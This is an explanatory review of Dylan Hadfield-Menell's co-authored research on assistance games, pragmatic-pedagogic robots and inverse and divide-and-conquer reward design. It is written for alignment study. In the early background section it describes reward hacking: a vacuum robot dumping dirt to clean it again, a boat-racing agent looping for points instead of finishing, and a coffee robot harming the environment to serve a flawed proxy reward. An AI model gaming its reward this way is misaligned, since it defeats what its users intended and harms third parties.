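# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's co-authored work on reward design, pedagogy and assistive robotics

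## Background: how a robot can infer what a person wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist and associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. On his university page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he gives his subject as AI alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems behave in line with the goals and values of their users and of society. He finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. While there, he co-wrote three short papers on how a robot can work out what a person wants.

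*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, by Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), came out as a preprint and then appeared at the International Symposium on Robotics Research. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), appeared at Robotics: Science and Systems. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), appeared at the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. The first authors of the three papers are Jaime Fisac, Ellis Ratner and Lawrence Chan, and the last author of all three is Anca Dragan, who co-chaired Hadfield-Menell's thesis committee with Stuart Russell.

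### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

A robot that plans needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states, actions or whole behaviours. The robot tries to make this number as large as possible, and that determines its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. Usually an engineer writes the reward function by hand, and it is easy to write one that looks sensible but rewards the wrong behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example: if a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

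This happens outside textbooks too. In his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes a boat-racing video game whose designers rewarded the AI player for its score because the score was easy to measure. The player found that it could raise its score by circling in the wrong direction and collecting an item, without ever winning the race. The planning worked correctly, but the proxy reward was at fault. A proxy reward is the reward function the designer writes down, which may differ from the one they had in mind.

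The thesis argues against expecting a more carefully written proxy to fix this. Suppose the owner of a coffee-making robot writes a reward covering the quality and price of the coffee. To free up money for better brewing equipment, the robot buys its beans from black-market growers who wreck the environment, because the proxy doesn't penalise environmental damage. Hadfield-Menell proves that this is the general pattern under certain conditions: the proxy leaves out something the person cares about, the things they care about compete for shared resources, and each brings diminishing returns. Optimising a fixed proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off, with no limit to how much worse, and a more capable robot causes this harm sooner.

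### Learning the reward from behaviour

The alternative is for the robot to learn the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. It is the reverse of planning, which derives a course of action from a reward function.

In a naive version of reward inference, the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell described the problem with this in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. After watching someone's morning routine, the robot would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead, so that it has coffee ready while the person is still washing.

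A deeper problem comes from two assumptions in IRL, which Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) spell out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot is assumed to be a passive observer, and the person is assumed to act as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making, because they don't show where the spare supplies are or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. A passive robot can't ask what the steam button does or try making the coffee itself. Many different reward functions also usually fit the same behaviour, and a person who ignores the robot does nothing to narrow them down.

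### The cooperative game of 2016

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proposed to treat the whole thing as a game between two players on the same side. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. Another name for it is an assistance game, though Hadfield-Menell himself uses that term for a wider family, with CIRL as the simplest member. (The family is still a going concern: the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists a 2025 paper called *Open-Universe Assistance Games*.)

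A CIRL game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes when they act, and a reward function with parameters θ that stay fixed throughout. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, and only the human sees its value. Both players then see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both try to maximise the same total reward. The robot has to choose its actions based on the states and actions it has seen so far.

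Malik and colleagues give a cooking example. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They score 1 if they end up with the right dish and 0 otherwise. Suppose the person wants soup. If she starts with meat, the robot learns nothing, since both recipes use it. If she starts with a tomato, the robot can rule out the sandwich and help properly from the next step on. The order would hardly matter if she were cooking alone, but here it affects how soon the robot can help. She benefits from informing the robot even without a bonus for teaching, because the robot's work counts towards her own reward.

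A person may even gain by doing something that would be a mistake if she were alone. In the 2016 paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Here the person has θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

- Acting as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot running IRL concludes that θ is somewhere below one half, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her.
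- If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she is about indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

So she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. This proves that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects expert behaviour.

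The 4.1 is an example of regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best possible behaviour. With θ = 0.49 the best the robot could do is 50, it got 45.9, and the difference is its regret. When someone chooses repeatedly, regret adds up over the rounds. Writing $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ for the average reward of the option taken in round $t$, the total is

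$$\sum_t (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

If the best drink is worth 0.8 on average and you choose the one worth 0.5 ten times, your regret is 3. Lower regret is better, and zero means you chose the best drink every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, on a grid where some places were worth more than others. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time, then the robot took over from a random position. An "expert" human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An "instructive" human also visited the other good spot. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had significantly lower regret after learning from the instructive human. Because the teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, I read this as evidence that teaching helps when it happens, but it leaves open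 whether people teach this way.

### What the 2016 solution takes for granted

A signal helps only if the robot reads it as the human intended. The robot needs a belief about the human's goal. To choose her signal, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot then needs a belief about hers, and so on without end, as Fisac and colleagues point out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this regress by imagining a single coordinator who gives each player a rule before the game begins. In the kitchen example, the human's rule might be "tomato if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich", and the robot knows this rule. The game then becomes a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state, and researchers already had algorithms for problems of that type.

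This approach relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the two players have coordinated perfectly before the human learns her own goal, and the 2016 paper calls programming both players with a set policy "clearly infeasible in reality". The second is that the human then follows her rule without error. Malik and colleagues stress that the robot's policy is optimal only if the human is guaranteed to pick the best action every time. The planning problem also grows very quickly, because the coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human. If each player has four possible actions (choosing one of three ingredients or doing nothing), there are 64 combinations of human rule and robot action for two recipes, and over four million for ten.

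*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, raises a different worry, that a human who knows θ might efficiently solve the game by simply transmitting it, after which both players would carry on with ordinary reinforcement learning. The game as defined doesn't represent why people find that hard. Malik and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the person in the kitchen cannot just name the dish. That seems a fair way to study the problem, but it means that whoever sets up a CIRL game has to build in the difficulty of stating one's goals by choosing which actions the human has.

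### Noisy choices and what a robot can learn from them

Real people slip, so a robot needs a model of choice that allows for mistakes. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be picked:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value}).$$

The coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by one unit, the person chooses at random when β = 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it 99% of the time when β = 5. As β grows without limit, the person approaches the perfectly rational human of the 2016 solution. Only the gap between the values matters, so the person often picks a slightly worse option but rarely a much worse one. "Value" can cover just the immediate reward or everything the person expects to follow from the action. Such a person is noisily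 optimal, meaning they know what is best and usually choose it, with some random error.

The robot also uses the model to determine how much to conclude from what it sees, by Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants. After each of the person's actions, it calculates how likely that action would have been under each hypothesis, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the action more likely. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

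Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and that the preferred drink is worth one unit more. The owner chooses coffee. If the robot assumes β = 1, it expects a coffee-lover to make this choice 73% of the time and a tea-lover 27% of the time, so its posterior for coffee is 73%. A second coffee raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If the robot had assumed β = 5, the first cup alone would have raised it to 99%. The robot learns faster this way if the owner is that reliable, but if the owner actually chooses at β = 1, the first cup will leave the robot 99% sure of the wrong drink more than a quarter of the time.

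The 2016 simulations support a slightly different version of this point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching. If it expects perfection instead, the human has no way to signal which reward function is hers among the many that share the same single best route.

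Tuning β does not help when choices that look like mistakes are deliberate. In the thesis's example, again about coffee, the owner keeps to a weekly calorie budget. She mostly orders rich drinks, but occasionally orders a light one when she expects to eat more that day. A robot that doesn't account for the budget treats the light orders as noise, "corrects" them, and serves only rich drinks.

### Where the papers sit in the thesis

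In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell argues that incomplete or incorrect incentives put an AI system at odds with the person it works for (chapter 3), and that systems that respond to uncertainty about the person's goal can reduce the problem (chapter 4). He also argues that the right model is an assistance game, because people act strategically towards a system that is learning from them. He includes Ratner and colleagues' work on reward design in chapter 4, as a way for a designer to supply a sequence of rewards over time.

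Chapter 5 is devoted to pedagogy. Hadfield-Menell argues there that a person who teaches the robot gets better results from it than one who merely acts well. He looks for pairs of policies that are best responses to each other, which he calls "pedagogic equilibria", a term he credits to Fisac and colleagues. In chapter 6, he examines how badly things go when the person's strategy differs from the one the robot expects. This chapter includes the work on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs), since a person who is still finding out what they like breaks the assumption of a fully informed teacher. Coming after the pedagogy chapter, the bandit work serves as a test of it, whereas Chan and colleagues had introduced it in 2019 as a problem about preference learning.

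Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. He said that building a present-day system as the solution to one would not by itself do much about existential risk, because the available methods of Bayesian inference could not track the uncertainty that a very advanced system would require.

Each of the three papers drops one assumption. Fisac and colleagues no longer assume a perfectly rational human who has coordinated with the robot beforehand. Ratner and colleagues no longer assume that a designer can write a single reward function that is right for all environments. Chan and colleagues no longer assume that people already know what they want.

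## Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment: a robot that expects to be taught

Fisac and colleagues keep the 2016 CIRL game but replace its perfectly rational human with one who is Boltzmann-rational and takes into account what the robot will conclude from her actions. The robot knows this and interprets her actions accordingly. They call the human pedagogic and the robot pragmatic. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where a pragmatic listener works out what a speaker meant from what she chose to say.

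### How the model works

Each turn starts with a state of the world $s$ and the robot's belief $b$, which gives a probability to each goal θ the human might have. The robot moves first, and the human sees its move before choosing hers. (People can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it has started.) The central quantity is $Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, the total reward the team can expect if θ is the true goal, the robot believes $b$, and the human and robot now take actions $a_H$ and $a_R$. A turn goes like this:

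1. The robot picks the action with the highest expected Q. It doesn't know θ, so it averages over the possible goals, weighted by its belief, and over the human's possible replies.
2. The human sees the robot's action and picks her own by the Boltzmann rule, with Q as the value:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)).$$

3. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the human's choice rule as the likelihood:

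$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

As in the original game, the human needs no extra reward for teaching. Q includes reward from later turns, so if two actions advance the task equally, the more informative one tends to have the higher Q.

The definition is circular. Q is this turn's reward plus the Q expected next turn, which depends on what the robot will believe by then. That belief depends on the human's choice rule, which depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last turn, as in ordinary planning. At each turn they look for a fixed point, meaning a choice rule for the human and an interpretation for the robot such that recomputing either one from the other changes nothing.

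This also ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs, because at the fixed point another round of reasoning about each other would not change either player's strategy. The human still needs to know what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume she can infer this from the robot's behaviour, and they treat any errors in her inference as part of the noise in her choices.

They took the idea from research on human teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who picks examples $d$ to convey a concept $h$, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help:

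$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Each equation depends on the other's result, and one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, then alternate between the two equations until neither result changes.

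Shafto and colleagues tested this with a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to convey the position of a rectangle. The model predicts that the teacher will put points in opposite corners. Eighteen students played the teacher, and 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, after correction for area. Students who believed a teacher had picked the points also tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners.

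That is decent evidence that people reason this way when teaching is their only job. But the human in Fisac and colleagues' model mainly wants the task done, and teaches only as far as that helps. The rectangle game doesn't show whether people still teach while they are busy cooking.

### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tested the model in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a human and a robot earn a reward only if they make the dish the human wants. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the robot's initial estimate is that salad is more likely, and on the second turn the human waits.

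A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the dish, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to correct it, so it infers from her waiting that she wants soup.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose the robot gives soup a probability of 0.2. If the literal robot thinks waiting is equally likely under either goal, it stays at 0.2. Suppose the pragmatic robot expects her to wait with probability 0.9 if she wants soup and 0.1 if she wants salad. Then its belief in soup becomes

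$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69,$$

and it starts making soup. In Fisac and colleagues' example the human acts identically with both robots, so the whole difference comes from how the robot interprets her.

They also ran games with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. The success rates were:

| Simulated human | Human ignores the robot's learning, robot is literal | Human is pedagogic, robot is pragmatic |
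|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very noisy) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair does better than the ordinary pair, even when the ordinary pair's human is perfectly rational. At β = 1, the human's choices are so noisy that the robot can barely pick up her signals.

Every human in this table is simulated, and the pedagogic ones follow the rule the pragmatic robot assumes. So the 97% is what you'd get if people behaved exactly as the model describes. The comparison also changes the human and the robot at the same time, so we can't tell which change produced the gain.

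Malik and colleagues, including Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, later ran simulations with four recipes to separate the effect of the human's teaching from that of the robot's model of the human. Averaged over several robots, teams with a pedagogic human made the right dish more than 90% of the time. When the human ignored the robot's learning, the success rate was about 70% if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. The robot's model mattered less. When a rational human taught, the pragmatic robots succeeded every time, and so did a literal robot that expected perfect play. Only a literal robot that expected noisy play did worse, at 75%. This suggests that much of the gain in ChefWorld came from the human's teaching.

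### Two limits the authors admit

The first limit is that there can be more than one fixed point. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a human presses a blue or a red button and the robot fetches a blue or a red object. Matching the colours is the natural convention, but swapping them is just as stable, because a human who expects the swap will press blue when she wants red, and the robot will be right to fetch red. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, and Fisac and colleagues leave building this tendency into robots to later work. Until then, some of the coordination problem from 2016 remains, because a robot that has computed one convention will misread a person using another.

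The second limit is computation. Finding the fixed points is still a planning problem much like the one in the 2016 solution, and nobody has an efficient general method for such problems. Malik and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed. The 2016 method searches through all the human's possible rules, whose number grows exponentially with the number of goals. But the human knows her goal, and the robot's intended response to each of her actions is already fixed during planning, so the planner can calculate what she would do under each goal and search only over the robot's own actions. In the earlier example with ten recipes, that leaves four options at each step instead of over four million.

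In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the old one took 395. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in about a third of a second. The new method also works for any human whose choices depend on Q, including a Boltzmann-rational one. In one solution, a human who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn because any useful ingredient might confuse the robot. Waiting meant soup in ChefWorld but means a sandwich here, so the robot has to infer its meaning each time from the alternatives she had.

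These kitchen tasks are still toy problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger problem without solving for the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier work had fewer than 20. The assistant learns a best response to a fixed model of the human that doesn't take the assistant's beliefs into account. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the row. So a robot can learn some of this behaviour without anyone solving for the equilibrium.

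### Do people teach, and should a robot count on it?

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people, most of them men with a technical background, who cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told them that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would only watch. The pragmatic "student" did better across all the tasks, but not significantly (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only with five recipes, the hardest setting. Ten of the 12 people preferred it, but they knew which robot was which, so I wouldn't make much of that. More interestingly, many said they had treated both robots much the same, and one described picking ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, which seems right.

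Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as literal or a literal person as a teacher. In their example, a robot learns from a demonstration whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain that grass is forbidden, and may be wrong if the person wasn't teaching.

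They prove that this holds generally. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff that human $H$ and robot $R$ share. $H_0$ is the literal human and $R_0$ the best response to her. $H_1$ is a human who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. Then:

- $U(H_1, R_1) \ge U(H_1, R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
- $U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_0)$, because teaching a literal robot does at least as well as not teaching it.
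- $U(H_0, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

Together, the three imply that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The only assumption about people is the mild one that their teaching doesn't make the result worse. But the pragmatic robot gets the best result with a teacher and the worst with a literal human, so the proof doesn't show which robot to build. That depends on how many people teach and how much the results differ. The proof also compares neighbouring levels of reasoning, so it doesn't directly cover Fisac and colleagues' fixed point, where the human is teaching a robot that is already pragmatic.

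The data weaken the case for the pragmatic robot more than the proof does. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a points penalty. In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the teaching condition, they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots then had to guess which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were teaching. That difference was not significant, but the theory had predicted a clear win for the pragmatic robot, which did win in simulations with model humans.

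Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach, and the rest looked more literal. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so the real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. A mixed model predicted people's behaviour much better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's guesses.

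That seems odd, but predicting actions from goals and inferring goals from actions are different tasks. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model can be better at one and worse at the other. Moved into the kitchen, it goes like this. Three people want soup: two fetch the blender and one waits. Six want salad: four chop spinach and two wait. Model A has these frequencies exactly right. Model B wrongly has salad-lovers waiting two times out of three, and makes the nine observed actions only a quarter as likely as A does. Only waiting is ambiguous, though. Starting from even odds, a robot using A is undecided when someone waits, while a robot using B leans two to one towards salad, which is right for two of the three people who waited. B therefore gives the nine true goals a higher joint probability, 4/27 against 1/8. (The paper prints 8/81 for B, which would reverse the result,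 but its data give 4/27.)

B wins here because its mistake offsets an error in the robot's starting odds, which are even although twice as many people want salad as soup. With the right starting odds, A would win. The example proves that better prediction can accompany worse inference, but it doesn't show that this happened with the 60 people.

Dragan returned to the question with Hong and Bhatia in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They prove that a tiny error in exactly the wrong place in the human model can make the inferred reward very wrong. They also prove that if choices respond smoothly to rewards, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Roughly, this condition means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. In a 2023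 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost", and concluded that better human models will probably lead to better reward models.

Alternatively, the robot can infer what kind of teacher it has. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), with Hadfield-Menell as last author, applied this idea to language. Its pragmatic listener inferred both what a speaker valued and how far ahead the speaker was planning. Using advice from 99 people on picking mushrooms, it earned an average reward of 0.94 on future choices, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener.

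### The 2026 reply: a robot that people can steer

Fernández Fisac, first author of the 2017 paper, answered the objection directly in July 2026. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and this time the human moves first. Two blocks are already stacked. The flat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

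Suppose she wants the flat shape, and the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.2. She puts her block at the side. The literal robot knows that someone who wants the flat shape would always do this, and that someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. Its belief in the flat shape can't rise above one third, however rational it takes her to be, so it puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape. It would also have built the tall shape if she had put her own block on top. Whenever its initial belief in the flat shape is below one third, the robot builds the tall shape wherever she puts her block.

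Their pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling with one extra round of reasoning. It starts with a human who ignores the robot, then works out how a literal robot would learn from her, how a human would teach that literal robot, and how best to respond to that teacher. A teacher who wants the tall shape puts her block on top, since this removes all doubt and has no downside for her. The robot therefore concludes from a block at the side that she wants the flat shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough for an optimal solution whenever each goal gets its own signal and signalling has no downside. The computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

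They claim that pragmatic robots respond more to human cues "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives people more control over the outcome. But they don't test a robot whose model of the human is wrong. Their results are proofs and computed beliefs for the block example, without human participants. The example is simple enough to work out the missing case by hand. Suppose one person in five wants the flat shape, the robot knows this, and everyone acts without slips. The share who get the shape they want is then:

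| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person does not teach | 80% | 60% |

The bottom row supports Milli and Dragan: people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching put their block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot misreads them. The 40% who fail with the pragmatic robot could succeed by putting their block on top next time, but the 20% who fail with the literal robot can't do anything about it. So the reply is good if people get several tries and notice what went wrong, but weak if they get a single try with a robot they don't understand. It also assumes that signaling carries no penalty and that people are very reliable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate that when the robot initially gives the true goal a low probability, the advantage of the right signal can become so small that only an almost perfectly rational person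 would act on it.

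## Divide-and-conquer reward design: one reward for each environment

The people in the kitchen and block games show the robot what they want by acting, but engineers usually write a reward function and then revise it. Suppose an engineer is programming a household robot arm to keep clear of the furniture, stay farther from fragile objects and keep a comfortable distance from people, especially their heads. She adjusts the weight on each of these goals until the arm moves well in one room. In the next room, the same weights bring it too close to a vase, and when she fixes that, the arm moves badly in the first room again.

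Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each room instead of one reward for all of them. The designer only has to get the reward right for one room at a time, but the robot then has several rewards and needs a single one for rooms it has never seen.

### A written reward as evidence

The method for combining these rewards comes from an idea about single rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. Because Alice never thought about lava, her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into it.

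Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, given the environment it was written for. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice's reward can't show which of the two she meant, so the robot should continue to treat both as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a robot to the pragmatic listener in linguistics. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he counts inverse reward design as an assistance game too.

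In their simulations, the robot drew a sample of the rewards Alice might have meant and planned for the worst case among them. It reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and it also avoided lava when it got only raw sensor readings that didn't identify lava. All the methods did much worse when the robot first had to sort each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because the robot will avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

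### Combining the rewards

Ratner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to several rewards at once. The designer writes a proxy $\tilde\theta_i$ for each environment $M_i$. Let $\xi_i$ be the path the robot takes there when it optimises that proxy. If the true reward is θ, the probability that she writes this proxy is

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(\xi_i; \theta))}{Z_i(\theta)},$$

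where $R(\xi_i; \theta)$ is the true reward of the path. This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that the designer is choosing among reward functions instead of actions, and β says how good she is at it. The robot multiplies these probabilities across the $N$ environments, along with whatever it believed at the start:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i).$$

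The normaliser $Z_i(\theta)$ adds up $\exp(\beta R)$ over all the proxies she could have written. Without it, a θ that gave every path a high score would seem to explain anything she wrote. Nobody can compute it exactly, because there are infinitely many possible proxies and each one requires planning a path. So Ratner and colleagues draw some proxies at random, plan a path for each and average the values of $\exp(\beta R)$.

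They then sample from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, which moves from one candidate θ to another. It always accepts a step to a more probable candidate and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one, so in the long run it visits each candidate in proportion to its probability. In a new environment, the robot plans with the mean of the samples.

Ratner and colleagues' method treats two proxies that lead to the same path as the same evidence, even if their weights differ, so it is not the same as averaging the designer's weights. Suppose she leaves the vase weight at 0 in the hallway, where there is no vase, and sets it to −8 in the living room. Averaging would give −4 and halve the penalty for no good reason. In Ratner and colleagues' method, the hallway proxy gives no evidence about the vase weight, because the arm would take the same path through the hallway whatever that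 weight was. Doubling all her weights in one room wouldn't change the evidence either, because the path would stay the same.

Here is a small example. Each environment has two possible paths, half of all possible proxies lead to each, and β = 2. Under reward A, the designer's path is worth 1 and the other 0. Under reward B, they are worth the same. The probability that she writes a proxy leading to her path is $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ under A and 0.5 under B. If the robot starts from even odds, the probability of A after two environments is

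$$\frac{0.88^2}{0.88^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.76.$$

The even split between the paths matters, because $Z$ counts proxies and not paths. With other splits, the probability of A comes out as follows:

| Share of proxies that lead to her path | After one environment | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

If nine proxies in ten lead to the designer's path, she could easily have ended up there without caring about it, but if only one in ten does, she was probably aiming for it. The robot therefore learns more from environments that are hard to get right.

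### Does it help people?

Ratner and colleagues ran two studies with online participants. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set the reward weights in five grid worlds with different types of terrain. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated seven-joint arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both independent design, with one reward per environment, and joint design, with a single reward for all environments. The researchers measured regret in environments that were not used for the design, including 100 randomly generated ones in the grid study.

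On average across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. All three differences were significant in both studies. In the grid study the ease rating more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the increase in the arm study must have been well below the average.

But this comparison tests two ideas at once. Independent design splits up the work, and it also treats the written rewards as evidence, while ordinary joint design takes its single reward literally. Ratner and colleagues therefore also tested joint design with the same inference, treating its one reward as evidence from all five environments. In the grid study this reduced its regret, but independent design still had significantly less, and the same was true for the arm.

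The equations suggest that the gap between the two methods comes from people getting more of the paths right, or nearly right, when they could work on one environment at a time. The inference uses only the paths, so if a person had got the right path in every environment with both methods, the robot would have reached the same posterior either way, apart from sampling error.

In the grid study, participants always did independent design first. Ratner and colleagues say this may have put independent design at a slight disadvantage, since people had more practice by the time they got to joint design. They could also have been tired by then, which would have the opposite effect. In the arm study, the order varied and the results were similar, so the order probably doesn't explain much.

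The more serious problem is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they were supposed to produce. They did this because people might otherwise have disagreed about what a good path was, and because they needed a known true reward to calculate regret. As a result, the studies only test how well people can turn a known path into weights. A real designer also has to decide how the robot should move, and someone who decides this room by room may be less consistent than someone who sees all the rooms together. Ratner and colleagues leave testing the method "in the wild" to future work.

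### When splitting the work pays off

Three more grid-world experiments, with 80 new participants each, tested how much the results depend on the choice of environments. Independent design still did better overall, taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret on average, but these gains were much smaller than in the main studies.

The first experiment varied how many reward functions produce the desired path in an environment. People finished an environment faster when many rewards worked, but regret was lower when few did. This matches the pattern in the table above, where a reward that is hard to find gives more information about what the designer wants. Independent design reduced regret significantly when many rewards worked in each environment, but not when few did. Independent design is most useful when each environment is easy on its own and finding one reward for all of them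 is hard.

The second varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each environment. Independent design had an advantage when three or four appeared. With all five, the designer has to balance every terrain type in each environment even when designing independently, and with only two, the trade-off is trivial under either method. The advantage was clearest in the ease ratings. For time and regret, it appeared only in the comparisons the researchers had planned in advance, and not after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

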